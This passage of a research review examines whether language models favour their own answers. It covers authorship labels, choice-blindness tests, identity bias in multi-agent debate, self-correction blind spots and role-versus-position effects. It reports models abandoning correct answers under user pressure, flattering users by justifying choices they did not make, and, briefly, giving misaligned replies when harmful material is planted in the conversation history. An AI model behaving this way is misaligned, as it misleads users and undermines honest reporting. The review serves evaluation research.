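The note raised the flip rate in all seven models, by 7.1 points on average. Nikeghbal and colleagues observe that it had little effect on models whose flip rates were already near the top or bottom of the range. Llama-3.1-8B had no room to rise. But GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-26B started from almost the same rate, and the note had a much larger effect on GPT-5.1, so the starting rate cannot fully explain the size of the effect.

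This design reverses the latitude experiment, in which Kumaran and colleagues attached the label to the answer that the model might give up. Nikeghbal and colleagues attached it to the argument against that answer. A model that gave extra weight to anything presented as its own would keep its answer more often in the first experiment and change it more often in the second. The increase in flips in the second experiment is therefore compatible with a preference for the model's own text, but it is not defence of the current answer.

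Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that the note appeals to self-consistency, so that a model defers to what it believes it said before. The note also gives the model a good reason to doubt itself. A model that learns it reached a different conclusion in another session effectively has two conflicting results from equally reliable attempts, and no obvious reason to prefer the more recent one. But the note omits that the model was instructed to write the argument. If the model had known this, it could reasonably have ignored the fact that the argument was its own.

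The comparison is also between an argument with a named author and one with none. The researchers never told the models that a different model had written the argument, so naming any source that could claim to have considered the question might have raised the flip rate. They did swap in ten-sentence arguments written by other models, but presented them anonymously. The average flip rate was 50.2 percent with the model's own arguments and 48.6 percent with those of other models. This swap tests whether it matters who wrote the argument, but leaves untested whether it matters who the model is told wrote it.

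Both prompts asked for the correct answer "given this new reasoning", which probably made models switch more often in both cases. The phrase cannot by itself explain the difference between the two rates, because it was the same in both prompts. All the arguments also supported wrong answers, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would be just as receptive to a sound argument attributed to itself. If it were, the label would be useful for correcting mistakes.

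How easily a reader can check an argument seems to affect the flip rate. Averaged over models, lengths and labels, the rate was 20.9 percent in elementary mathematics and 80.8 percent in questions on moral disputes. If checking makes the author matter less, the note should also have a smaller effect in mathematics. Comparing flip rates under the two labels within each subject would test this.

### Telling a model that it chose the other option

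An experimenter can also misreport the choice itself. Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when a person fails to notice. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the pictures before asking them to explain their choice. The participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made.

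*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated this with people comparing replies from AI systems. Fifty participants each judged 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants missed 91 percent of the swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people link Lucifer with the planet Venus. The participant was then shown the rejected reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised its "specific and accurate information".

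The participants could no longer see both replies, and they had little reason to care which was better. Wu's blind analysis of their explanations also found that some participants who had not reported a swap gave reasons that matched the reply they had originally chosen. So missing a swap does not always mean that someone has adopted the other preference.

Wu then gave 200 pairs of replies to 15 language models. Each model picked a reply and explained why, and its answer stayed in the conversation. In the next message, Wu congratulated the model on preferring the reply it had not chosen and asked what made that one stronger. A control message used the same wording but named the reply the model had chosen. In a third condition, Wu again named the model's actual choice, but added that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider.

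Nine models accepted the false report in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 percent. Pressure was far more effective, with a median rate of giving way of 91.4 percent among the 13 models that received the correct version of that condition. (A coding error had combined the pressure with a false report for the other two.) Most models could tell which reply they had chosen but abandoned it when the user disagreed.

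In the pressure condition, models gave up their choices even though Wu confirmed that the choices were their own. This is hard to reconcile with a strong tendency to defend an answer because it is one's own, but it does not rule out a weaker tendency. Wu did not put the same pressure on choices that the models believed were someone else's, which they might have given up even more often. The choices were also judgements between two replies, where deferring to the user has little downside.

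In another version, Wu had the models give only the label of the reply they preferred, with no explanation. Acceptance of calm misreports rose significantly in four of the 15 models, and in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still rejected almost all the false reports, and one became better at rejecting them. Wu concludes that some models detect a false report by comparing it with their earlier explanation, while others reexamine the replies.

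A model may accept the report without believing it. The message asks it to explain what makes the other reply stronger, and a cooperative model might do that without disputing the premise. The results still bear on the latitude experiment, in which Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that another model had written "My answer is b", a sentence in Gemma's own turn. That sentence, like Wu's bare labels, gives a model little evidence against a false account of its origin. If the turn had contained a long explanation, the claim that another model wrote it might have been less convincing.

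### Debates without names

In a multi-agent debate, several copies of a model, or several different models, answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. The usual prompt identifies each agent's own answer. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed this information to see how much it mattered. Their main experiment used five copies of the same model, each of which saw its own previous answer and that of one peer.

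They looked at the cases in which the two answers differed. Conformity is the share of these in which the agent switched to its peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it kept its own. The two need not add up to 1, because the agent could also choose a third option. The difference between them is a measure of how far the agent leans towards its peer, and the effect of the names is the change in that difference when they are taken away:

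identity bias coefficient = (conformity − obstinacy) with names − (conformity − obstinacy) without names

A positive coefficient means that the names favour the peer, and a negative one that they favour the agent's own answer. The reason for subtracting comes from a simple model of belief. An agent starts with some amount of belief in each option, and each answer it reads adds to the amount for that option. An answer under its own name adds w_own, and one under a peer's name adds w_peer. The chance that the agent gives an option is that option's share of the total, so

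conformity − obstinacy = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (w_peer − w_own)] / total belief

Without names, the two weights should be equal, so the second bracket disappears. Subtracting then removes the difference in belief and leaves only the difference in weights.

The coefficient was positive in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest was for Qwen2.5-32B on questions in professional medicine. With names, the model took its peer's answer in 80.0 percent of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2 percent, compared with 51.2 and 48.8 percent without names. The coefficient is therefore 0.608 − 0.024 = 0.584. Both negative coefficients came from Mistral-7B, and one was marginal. The other was on school mathematics problems, where the model kept its own answer in 53.5 percent of disagreements with names and 45.9 percent without.

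Most models therefore gave more weight to an answer when it was someone else's, which is the opposite of defending an answer because it is their own. Choi and colleagues call this sycophancy, but it could also be a sensible response to incomplete information. A model has no reason to trust a copy of itself more than itself, but the prompt did not identify the peer as a copy. A model that took the peer for an independent source would be right to give the peer's answer extra weight.

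Removing the names also changed other parts of the prompt. The standard version put the agent's own answer first and its peer's second, while the anonymous version shuffled them. A preference for whichever answer came last would therefore have counted as identity bias. The standard version also introduced the peer's answer as the opinion of "other agents" and told the agent to consider "these agents' opinions" in updating its response, which reads like an instruction to take account of the peer. In the anonymous version, the same instruction covered both answers. A cleaner test would use shuffled answers and an instruction to consider both opinions in both versions, so that only the names differed.

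The anonymous results show roughly how precise the measure is. When identical agents read two unnamed answers in random order, they have no way to tell which is theirs, so conformity and obstinacy should be equal on average, but the difference between them ranged from −0.157 to 0.111. Nine of the 20 coefficients are smaller than 0.157 in size, so they are hard to interpret individually. For Llama-3.1-8B on the medical questions, the difference was 0.151 with names and −0.157 without, so about half of its coefficient of 0.307 comes from a baseline that should have been zero. The largest effects, such as those for the two Qwen models, are well outside the range of the anonymous results.

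Anonymity did make agents better at keeping correct answers. In the medical debates with Qwen2.5-32B, the rate at which an agent gave up a right answer for its peer's wrong one fell by 64.3 percent in relative terms, while the rate at which it replaced a wrong answer with its peer's right one fell by only 14.9 percent. Removing names, or the instructions that went with them, may help in practice even if the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

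### What a label can change

A label changes what the model is told about who wrote the text, but not the text's actual origin, its role slot or how closely it resembles what the model would have written. If the model has other evidence of authorship, the label competes with that evidence, as Wu's false reports did with the models' earlier explanations.

This makes it difficult to interpret an experiment in which the label has no effect. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) reports a pilot in which two models saw the same drafts with suggested corrections. One sentence described each draft either as the model's own or as another AI model's. A program, not a language model, had confirmed that the corrections were valid. The models accepted 44.3 percent of the corrections when the draft was labeled as their own and 43.5 percent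 when it was labeled as another model's.

With 35 corrections to 11 drafts, the margin of error was about ±9.5 points, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. Guey and Bougault also considered the label weak evidence of authorship, because the model had not written the draft in that conversation. About half of the rejections occurred because the corrections repeated one another. Khullar and colleagues similarly found that stating who wrote code barely changed models' ratings of it. However, a model may rate a text the same under both names either because authorship does not affect its ratings or because it does not treat the stated authorship as true.

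An experimenter can check whether the model believes the label by copying the conversation and asking, in the copy only, who wrote the answer. Asking in the main conversation would draw attention to authorship and might alter the result. If the model names a different author from the one it was told, the label has failed, and the lack of an effect is little evidence about ownership. A matching reply is weaker evidence that the label worked, because the model may just be repeating the prompt.

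When a label has an effect, the main difficulty is that the model may be responding to how reliable it thinks each source is. Stating the same accuracy for both sources helps, for example by telling Gemma that it and LLM 1 are each right 76 percent of the time. The two answers would still not be equally informative, because the model's own answer may only repeat what it already believes, while LLM 1's could be new evidence. An ideal reasoner would therefore still favour LLM 1. If a model kept its own answer more often under these conditions, with matching wording and advice, good judgement would be an unlikely explanation.

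Even that would show only how a model responds when someone tells it who gave the answer. In an ordinary conversation, the model has to infer authorship from the text and the role tokens around it.

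## Placing the same error in the model's turn or in someone else's

An experimenter can also move the text from one role slot to another without saying who wrote it. Tsui, and separately Chen and colleagues, put the same false statement in the model's own turn or in another message and counted how often the model corrected it. A model that corrects an error only when it comes from someone else clearly knows enough to correct it, so ignorance cannot explain why it leaves the error alone in its own turn. It may be protecting its own work, but it may also have had no reason to look at the error again, or it may have reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

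### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui's benchmark contains three sets of errors. The easiest has 286 trivial questions with answers that are off by one or reversed. For the second, Tsui had GPT-4.1 insert a mistake into solutions to 1,313 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The hardest has 448 solutions to more advanced problems in which a language model made a mistake without being told to.

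In the internal condition, Tsui placed the error in the assistant's turn as a prefill and let the model carry on writing. In the external condition, the same words came at the end of the user's message, and the model replied in a new turn. A judge model then checked whether it reached the right final answer. The self-correction blind spot compares the two rates:

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's turn) / P(right answer | error in the user's message)

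A blind spot of 0 means the location of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, got 65.2 percent of the school problems right when the error was in the user's message and 1.9 percent when the error was in its own turn, so its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 0.97.

Across 14 open-weight models without extended reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. Because the blind spot is a ratio, similar values can come from very different gaps between the two rates. Llama-3.1-8B also had a blind spot of 89 percent on the hardest problems, but its rates there were 18.1 and 2.0 percent, a gap of 16 points compared with 63 on the school problems.

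The two conditions also differ in what the model has to do next. A user who writes "The answer is 3" is presumably waiting for a response, and a correction is an obvious one. When the same sentence is in the assistant's turn, the question already has an answer, and the model can end the turn. Ending it there is not resistance to correction, because nobody has objected to the answer. Tsui acknowledges that this design cannot vary role and turn position independently, and therefore limits the conclusion to conversational role rather than authorship.

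Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. On the school problems, mean accuracy rose from 18.3 to 79.6 percent, close to the 88.1 percent that the models achieved when the error was in the user's message. "But" and "However" raised accuracy only to about 60 percent. The error was still in the model's own turn, so the assistant role does not prevent a model from correcting itself. However, once "Wait" has been added, the model does not have to decide to reconsider, and merely continuing the text will tend to produce a correction. The result therefore does not explain why models so rarely correct themselves unprompted.

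None of the errors in these tests came from the tested model, so the tests measure the effect of whose turn an error appears in, not whether the model produced it. Studies of how models rate code they generated address the effect of origin more directly. However, Tsui ran a smaller test on errors that three models had made and failed to correct. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them, which Tsui treats as a lower bound on the share they could have caught.

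But the success rate in the model's own turn is zero by construction here, because Tsui selected errors that the model had left uncorrected. Almost any change to the prompt might produce a few successes by giving the model another attempt. A fairer baseline would also change the prompt but keep the error in the assistant's turn.

### Repeating the claim under another role

Chen and colleagues studied models working as agents, which write their reasoning in marked thought blocks before they answer. They had a model solve a task and kept its reasoning. They then added a thought block containing a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and let the model continue for two turns. They dropped the task if the model corrected the claim.

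For the remaining tasks, the researchers added an instruction to audit the reasoning, explicitly identify any wrong intermediate result and correct it before giving the final answer. In the baseline condition, the false claim appeared only in the model's thought block. In the other four conditions, a second copy appeared just before the audit instruction, in one of four places: a user message, a user message beginning with "Wait", the output of a calculator tool, or a system message presented as a memory entry. The program checked that every copy matched the original byte for byte. A judge model then decided whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

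They ran 12 combinations of model and task type, with 30 tasks in each. In 10 of them, at least one kind of relabelling significantly raised the share of replies that flagged the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine of the 10 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest increase was for Llama-3.3-70B on puzzles about the order of five items. It never flagged the false claim when it appeared only in the model's own thoughts, but flagged it in 93.3 percent of cases when a user message repeated it.

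These gains do not depend only on whether a claim is the model's own or someone else's. On mathematics, the same Llama model flagged 86.7 percent of errors presented as memory entries but only 3.3 percent of those presented as calculator output. A calculator is more clearly a separate source than a memory, which in an agent often holds the agent's own notes. If models were mainly less willing to flag their own errors, this one should have flagged the calculator errors at least as often as the memory errors.

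The way Chen and colleagues chose their tasks probably makes the gap look larger than it would be in ordinary use. They kept only tasks where the model had failed to correct the claim in its own thoughts, and did not remove those where it would also have missed the claim in a user message. They accept that their figures describe these selected tasks and not how often models overlook errors in general.

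### Separating the role from the extra copy

The original claim stays in the thought block in every condition, so relabelling it also means repeating it. The second copy could help simply by drawing attention to the claim just before the audit. To check this, Chen and colleagues put the second copy in another thought block of the model's own. They also ran what amounts to a ladder of wrappers, from plain brackets to a labelled system message, and replaced the word "memory" with a nonsense word. All of these tests used Qwen2.5-72B and the same 30 mathematics tasks:

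| Where the second copy appears | Tasks flagged (of 30) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No second copy | 5 | 16.7% |
| In another thought block | 7 | 23.3% |
| In a system message, with the nonsense tag "xqzy" | 9 | 30.0% |
| In plain brackets | 10 | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE" | 11 | 36.7% |
| Inside a neutral tag, "x" | 12 | 40.0% |
| In a user message | 13 | 43.3% |
| In a calculator's output | 13 | 43.3% |
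| In a system message, tagged as memory | 21 | 70.0% |

Repeating the claim in the model's own thoughts had little effect, so neither repetition nor a position near the end of the prompt can explain the jump from 16.7 to 70 percent. Setting the claim apart with brackets or a neutral tag raises the rate to between 33 and 40 percent, and Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 points to the role tag.

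However, that last step both puts the claim in a system message and calls it a memory. When the nonsense tag "xqzy" replaced "memory", the copy was still in a system message, but the model flagged it no more often than a copy in plain brackets. The system role therefore seems to have added nothing by itself, and most of the increase came from the word "memory". Other meaningful words in the same position ("note", "context", "reference" and "retrieved") gave flagging rates of 50 to 63 percent.

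The user message and the calculator output did only one task better than the neutral tag. For this model and these problems, the gain from attributing the claim to another speaker could come almost entirely from separating it from the surrounding reasoning. Chen and colleagues did not run the ladder on Llama-3.3-70B, whose rate rose from zero to 60 percent with a plain user message, so the same may not be true of that model.

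With only 30 tasks, the order of the middle rows means little. When Chen and colleagues reran two of the conditions for another comparison, the baseline rose from 16.7 to 30 percent and the memory condition from 70 to 80 percent, although they had set the sampling temperature to zero both times. The 47-point gap between a second copy in a thought block and one in a memory entry is much too large to be explained by such drift.

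### Failing to flag an error and defending it

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes two ways a model can recover from an error. The model can identify the error, or it can reach the right answer without any text acknowledging a mistake. Defending an error, by contrast, means keeping it despite a reason to give it up, such as an objection or contrary evidence.

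Chen and colleagues count only explicit flagging, so a model that silently works out the right answer gets no credit. When they scored the final answers instead, most of the difference between conditions disappeared:

| Where the claim appears | Qwen2.5-72B: flagged | Qwen2.5-72B: right answer | Llama-3.3-70B: flagged | Llama-3.3-70B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own thoughts only | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
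| Also in a user message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Also in a calculator's output | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Also in a memory entry | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

None of the changes in final answers was statistically significant, though with only 30 tasks the experiment could have missed moderate changes. Llama never flagged the claim in its own thoughts, yet it answered 70 percent of the problems correctly. Its final answers were most accurate when the claim appeared in the calculator output, which it hardly ever criticized, and least accurate when the claim appeared in the memory entry, which it criticized most. Chen and colleagues suggest that when a model commits to a replacement value, that value is sometimes wrong too. A low flagging rate cannot show that a model is keeping a mistaken answer, because these models usually abandoned the mistake.

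Reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before replying, also recover silently. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors into the thinking of four such models. In one case, the false sum 3 + 4 = 6 led to a price of $20 in the model's thinking, but its final answer was the correct $18. Three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 recovered silently in 55 to 78 percent of the school mathematics problems and explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6 percent. But Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected the error in 42.7 percent of these problems and recovered silently in 20.1 percent.

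A model might produce this pattern by ignoring its earlier thinking and solving the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, so that the model had only the corrupted reasoning to work from, and still found silent recoveries. The explanation hardly matters for the question of ownership, because a model that discards its earlier reasoning is not defending it either.

A model's internal state may also register an error that its text does not acknowledge. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activations whether its reasoning was right. Given one right and one wrong piece of reasoning, it ranked them correctly about 95 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a classifier that used only the text. The models rated their confidence in wrong reasoning at 4.55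 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.87 they gave to correct reasoning. Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to correct the errors, which suggests that it reflects the quality of the computation without controlling what the model does next, rather than that the model is hiding its mistakes.

Planted errors probably exaggerate how often silent recovery happens. When Phan and colleagues left the reasoning unaltered, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model's thinking was wrong on 17.5 percent of the school problems, and its final answer corrected only about one in nine of these errors. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports finding silently corrected mistakes in natural reasoning only where the model had probably seen the question in training. A capable model can easily catch a planted arithmetic slip, but the mistakes it makes unaided tend to be on problems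 it finds difficult.

### Keeping a wrong answer in the face of evidence

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) came closer to measuring defence because they counted how often models kept a wrong answer after seeing evidence against it. They asked four open-weight models difficult research questions without any sources and collected each model's own wrong answers. They then replayed each wrong answer in the assistant's turn ("The answer is …") and supplied passages that contained the right one.

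Three of the models rarely repeated the error. Gemma 4 31B repeated it in 0.6 percent of responses, Qwen3.5 in 2.1 percent and gpt-oss-120b in 3.0 percent. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano repeated it in 27.5 percent. Nemotron got 73.2 percent of the questions right when it saw the passages without an earlier answer, and 57.2 percent when it saw the same passages with its wrong answer.

Nemotron's result shows that seeing an earlier answer can outweigh good evidence, but it does not show that it matters whose answer it is. When a user claimed to be certain of the same wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron repeated it in 49.1 percent of responses, more often than when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn. The user's wording was more forceful than the assistant's, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the speaker. Still, the difference is the opposite of what we would expect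 if the model were defending its own answer. It is consistent with user–assistant bias, the tendency of many instruction-tuned models to trust a user's statements over an assistant's.

One of Chen and colleagues' results seems to suggest the opposite. On mathematics tasks that Qwen2.5-72B could solve, they inserted a wrong claim and counted how often the model adopted it in its final answer. The model did so about 83 percent of the time when the claim was in its own thoughts, and at most 3.3 percent when it came from a user, a tool or a memory entry.

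This is a difference in what the model believes, or at least uses, as well as in what it flags. But nobody had challenged the claim. An intermediate result in a chain of reasoning is meant for the next step to use, whereas the same figure in a separate message is an assertion that the model can check against its own working. A short instruction was also enough to change how the model treated the separate message. When Chen and colleagues told it to treat the memory entry as true and not to verify it, adoption rose from 3.3 to 70 percent.

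### Why models pass over errors in their own turn

If models were protecting their own work, they should show some resistance when instructed to look for mistakes in it. Chen and colleagues tried several such instructions with the claim left in Qwen's thoughts. Qwen flagged the error 3.3 percent of the time when told that its previous thoughts might contain errors, never when told that its arithmetic might be wrong, and 23.3 percent of the time when asked to restate each intermediate result and then verify it. In all three versions, it recalculated the answer correctly but rarely mentioned the false step. It was apparently willing to change its answer but lacked the habit of saying which earlier statement had been wrong.

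Chen and colleagues call the missing property addressability, meaning that the model can treat a claim as a separate object to name and reject. They argue that a model has difficulty singling out a sentence in the middle of its reasoning, but can refer to a memory entry as "the memory" and contradict it. This explanation fits the gains from brackets and neutral tags, which set the claim apart without attributing it to anyone else.

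Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, provide further support, since they improved error-finding without attributing the reasoning to a different speaker. They had eight models write their reasoning one complete step at a time, then give the number of the first wrong step. The models located their errors more accurately this way than when they wrote continuous reasoning and had to quote the faulty passage, and the advantage grew with model size. Writing in steps may also change the reasoning itself, so the numbering may not account for the whole improvement.

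The other explanation, which *Physics of Language Models* (2024) had conjectured, is that training text contains few corrections. Tsui tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces from a dataset rich in corrections. The blind spot fell by 76.0 percent, and accuracy on school problems with an error in the model's turn rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent, even though more than 98 percent of the traces were not about mathematics. This is good evidence that training controls the behaviour, but the original blind spot could still have been a learned reluctance to contradict oneself, since the same training could equally have removed that.

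These two explanations are compatible, and Chen and colleagues combine them. A simpler tendency to continue the text probably contributes too. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted thoughts about an unrelated question into a reasoning model's thinking, such as a passage on photosynthesis in a problem about polynomials. When asked whether such thoughts addressed the question, large models almost always answered correctly that they did not. Yet the same models often continued with the irrelevant topic when it appeared in their own thinking. Yang and colleagues examined 30 such failures in the largest model, and in 28 of them it had continued the inserted line of thought. A passage about photosynthesis gives the model no answer to defend, so ownership is unlikely to explain why the model continued it.

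Self-protection has the least support of these explanations, but neither design tests it directly. A more direct test would use two memory entries with the same tag, position and false claim, one described as the model's own earlier note and the other as another agent's. If the model also had to decide whether to keep the claim after seeing evidence against it, the experiment would test defence as well as flagging.

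### Reasoning models and ceilings

Tsui repeated the experiment on reasoning models and found small or negative blind spots. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters got 91.6 percent of the school problems right when the error was in its own turn and 88.9 percent when it was in the user's message. Qwen3-14B allows a closer comparison, because the same weights can run with or without extended thinking. Averaged over the three sets of errors, its accuracy with the error in its own turn was 11.7 percent without thinking and 84.3 percent with it. A fixed tendency to keep everything in the assistant's turn therefore can't explain why the model leaves errors alone when it runs without thinking.

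Relabelling also had less consistent effects in Chen and colleagues' reasoning models. Qwen3-30B flagged 53.3 percent of errors presented as its own thoughts. Relabelling them as a memory entry raised this by 30 points, but relabelling them as a plain user message made no significant difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B already flagged 76.7 percent. Relabelling raised this by 16.7 points, or five of the seven remaining tasks, but the gain was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-R1 flagged every error in every condition, though this was in only 57 trials.

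When a model scores 100 percent in all conditions, the experiment can't show whether the speaker matters. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, had a similar problem in a smaller comparison, where its baseline was 82.4 percent. These results show that such models can flag a simple error in their own reasoning when asked, but not that they treat all speakers alike. Testing this would require errors that the models sometimes miss regardless of who makes them.

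Longer errors may be suitable for this comparison. Yang and colleagues inserted complete wrong solutions into the thinking of distilled R1 models, and the models' accuracy fell far below what they achieved from scratch. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for wrong solutions and for full-length solutions to a slightly altered question, but it still reached at most about half of the original level. The models were also poor at recognizing the wrong solutions when shown them separately and asked whether they were correct, so difficulty in checking a long argument could explain much of the failure.

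## Separating role labels from position and conversation format

Moving an answer from the assistant's turn to the user's message changes the answer's position and the conversation format as well as the speaker. In the latitude experiment, the answer "b" has its own turn, between the message with the question and the message with the adviser's opinion. If an experimenter deletes that turn and adds "Another model answered b" to the user's message, the conversation shrinks from three messages to one and the role tokens around the answer disappear. The answer may also end up closer to the final request or on the other side of the question. The request usually changes too, because it makes no sense to ask a model to keep "your answer" if it has not given one.

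Any of these changes can alter the result by itself. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that, across eight models, spreading a task over several turns instead of giving it in one message lowered accuracy by 36.3 points on average. Extra turns of clarification that changed neither the task nor the right answer lowered it by another 4.4 points. A model that repeats a mistake in a long conversation may therefore just be less accurate there.

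Message boundaries affect which instruction a model favours, even when both instructions have the same role. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, such as different rules for capitalizing the field names in a data file. In one test, both instructions came in the user role, either in one message or in two. Qwen3.5-27B, without extended thinking, favoured the first instruction in 89.2 percent of cases when both were in one message and 53.5 percent when they were in separate messages. Separating them reduced this share in every model, by 20 to 61 percentage points.

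The wording of the request can also determine whether the role matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment in which the same harmful material appeared in a conversation's history as either the assistant's messages or a tool's output. When the request was neutral, at most 4.8 percent of replies were misaligned in either role. When instructed to continue, Grok gave misaligned replies to 35.2 percent of the finance prompts if the material was in the assistant's messages, and to fewer than 2 percent if it was in the tool's output. The same instruction raised Gemini's rate by about 45 percentage points in both roles.

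The chat template may insert text that the experimenter never wrote. Laddha and colleagues compared a policy in the system message with the same labelled policy at the start of a user message. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the policy less often when it was in the system message. But the templates also put the tool descriptions in the system turn, so the policy was beside them in one version and after them in the other. In the formatting tasks, which had no such tools, no model showed this drop. To find differences like this, an experimenter has to inspect the final string as well as the list of messages.

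### Moving a piece of advice between messages

Ni separated role from position by moving one paragraph of advice around an otherwise fixed prompt. The tested model, Qwen3.5-27B, explained its reasoning in two to four sentences before answering. Ni chose 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark, that the model had answered correctly in all seven preliminary tests. The advice named the wrong option that the model had found most tempting. In some trials the advice only named this option, and in others it added a persuasive false argument written by Claude Opus 5.5.

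The paragraph of advice appeared at the end of the system message, at the start of the user's message, or between the answer options and the request to answer. The first two places are adjacent in the string, so moving the advice between them changes its role and almost nothing else. Moving it within the user's message changes only its position.

| Where the advice stands | Errors after a bare wrong note | Errors after a note with a false argument |
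|---|---|---|
| End of the system message | 10.9% | 61.6% |
| Start of the user's message, before the question | 14.3% | 67.2% |
| In the user's message, after the options | 21.7% | 40.4% |

Without any advice, the model got 0.9 percent of the questions wrong. Changing the role while keeping the position the same shifted the error rate by 3.4 points for the bare note and 5.6 points for the note with an argument. Moving the argument from after the options to before the question raised the error rate by about 27 points. An experimenter who compared advice in the system message with advice after the options would therefore mostly measure the effect of position, and might mistake it for an effect of the system role.

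The evidence is weaker for the bare note. When Ni repeated the experiment with an independently written prompt, the error rate with the argument was again much higher when it came before the question than after the options (61.5 against 37.4 percent). With the bare note, the error rates in the three places were 13.2, 12.5 and 15.0 percent, so neither role nor position made much difference.

The wording of the advice mattered as much as its position. Attributing it to the organiser of the session or a named professor, instead of another participant, raised the error rate by about 10 points for a bare note and 25 points for an argument. Replacing "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure" with "The answer is B" raised it by about 16 points for a bare note and 27 points for an argument. Adding a few irrelevant everyday sentences after the bare note, on topics such as soup and tomatoes,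 lowered the error rate by 4 to 7 points. A prompt that adds a sentence about who wrote an answer therefore needs a control with a sentence of similar length that doesn't mention authorship.

Other models may respond differently to the role. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), moving a block of 160 rules from the system message to the start of the user's turn raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7. These effects are about as small as Ni's, but an experimenter can't assume their direction. Ni's experiment shows how misleading a change of position can be, but it doesn't measure the effect of the assistant role because Ni never put the advice in the assistant's turn.

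### The model's own solution under another name

Ni's second experiment did use the assistant's turn. It tested whether a model's written solution protects an answer from bad advice, and whether the protection depends on whose solution it appears to be. The main results come from 100 questions that the model had answered correctly in only three to five of the seven preliminary tests, chosen because its answers to them were easier to change.

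Ni first recorded the model's reasoning and answer to each question. In a new conversation, the model received the question and a sentence such as "Another participant says the answer is C", with or without a false argument. In one condition, the recorded solution appeared between the question and the advice as the model's own previous turn. In another, the same words appeared in the user's message as "Another participant's worked solution". The third condition included no earlier solution.

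A replayed solution can change the error rate before anyone gives advice, since a model that sees a correct solution is more likely to answer correctly. To allow for this, Ni ran each condition again with the advice deleted and everything else the same. Subtracting the error rate in this deleted-advice control gives the effect of the advice, and the protection is the amount by which the solution reduces that effect:

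protection = (error with advice − error without advice), no earlier solution
− (error with advice − error without advice), solution shown

These are the error rates on questions that the model had first answered correctly:

| Earlier solution | No advice | Bare wrong note | Note with a false argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 27.6% | 40.2% |
| Shown as the model's own turn | 2.1% | 1.9% | 20.5% |
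| Quoted as another participant's | 0.0% | 1.0% | 16.1% |

The bare note added 22.4 points to the error rate when there was no earlier solution, but nothing when the model's own solution was in view. Ni calculated how much protection an earlier solution gave, using only trials that had a readable answer in all the conditions involved. Protection against the bare note was 22.3 points when the solution was the model's own turn and 22.2 points when it was quoted. Protection against the false argument was 16.3 and 15.8 points, respectively.

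Most of the protection therefore did not depend on presenting the solution as the model's own. It could come from a general tendency toward consistency, or from the model sensibly using a worked solution whose steps it can check. Ni had an AI auditor check the answer key, and the auditor disputed about 11 percent of the answers it examined. Excluding the disputed questions reduced the protection but did not produce an advantage for placing the solution in the model's own turn.

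Even so, Ni could not rule out a difference of five points, partly because the set of questions was small. Against the false argument, the model's own turn likely gave between 4.0 points more protection and 9.2 points less. Some replies also reached the length limit before giving an answer. If all of these had favoured the model's own turn, it could have given up to 12 points more protection against the bare note.

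The bare note was also a poor test of ownership. The quoted solution had already reduced the error rate to 1.0 percent, so ownership could hardly have lowered it further. With the false argument, the error rate was 16.1 percent, which left more room for ownership to lower it.

The format could also have hidden an ownership effect, because only the quoted solution shared a message with the question and the advice. Laddha and colleagues found that this same model follows the first of two conflicting instructions much more often when both are in one message. If the same applies to answers, the shared message would have helped the quoted solution. For example, if sharing a message protected the quoted solution by five points and ownership protected the model's own solution by five, the two conditions would look identical. The direction of the format's effect is uncertain, though, because Laddha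 and colleagues tested instructions, and in Ni's main placement experiment a bare note did the most harm when it came last.

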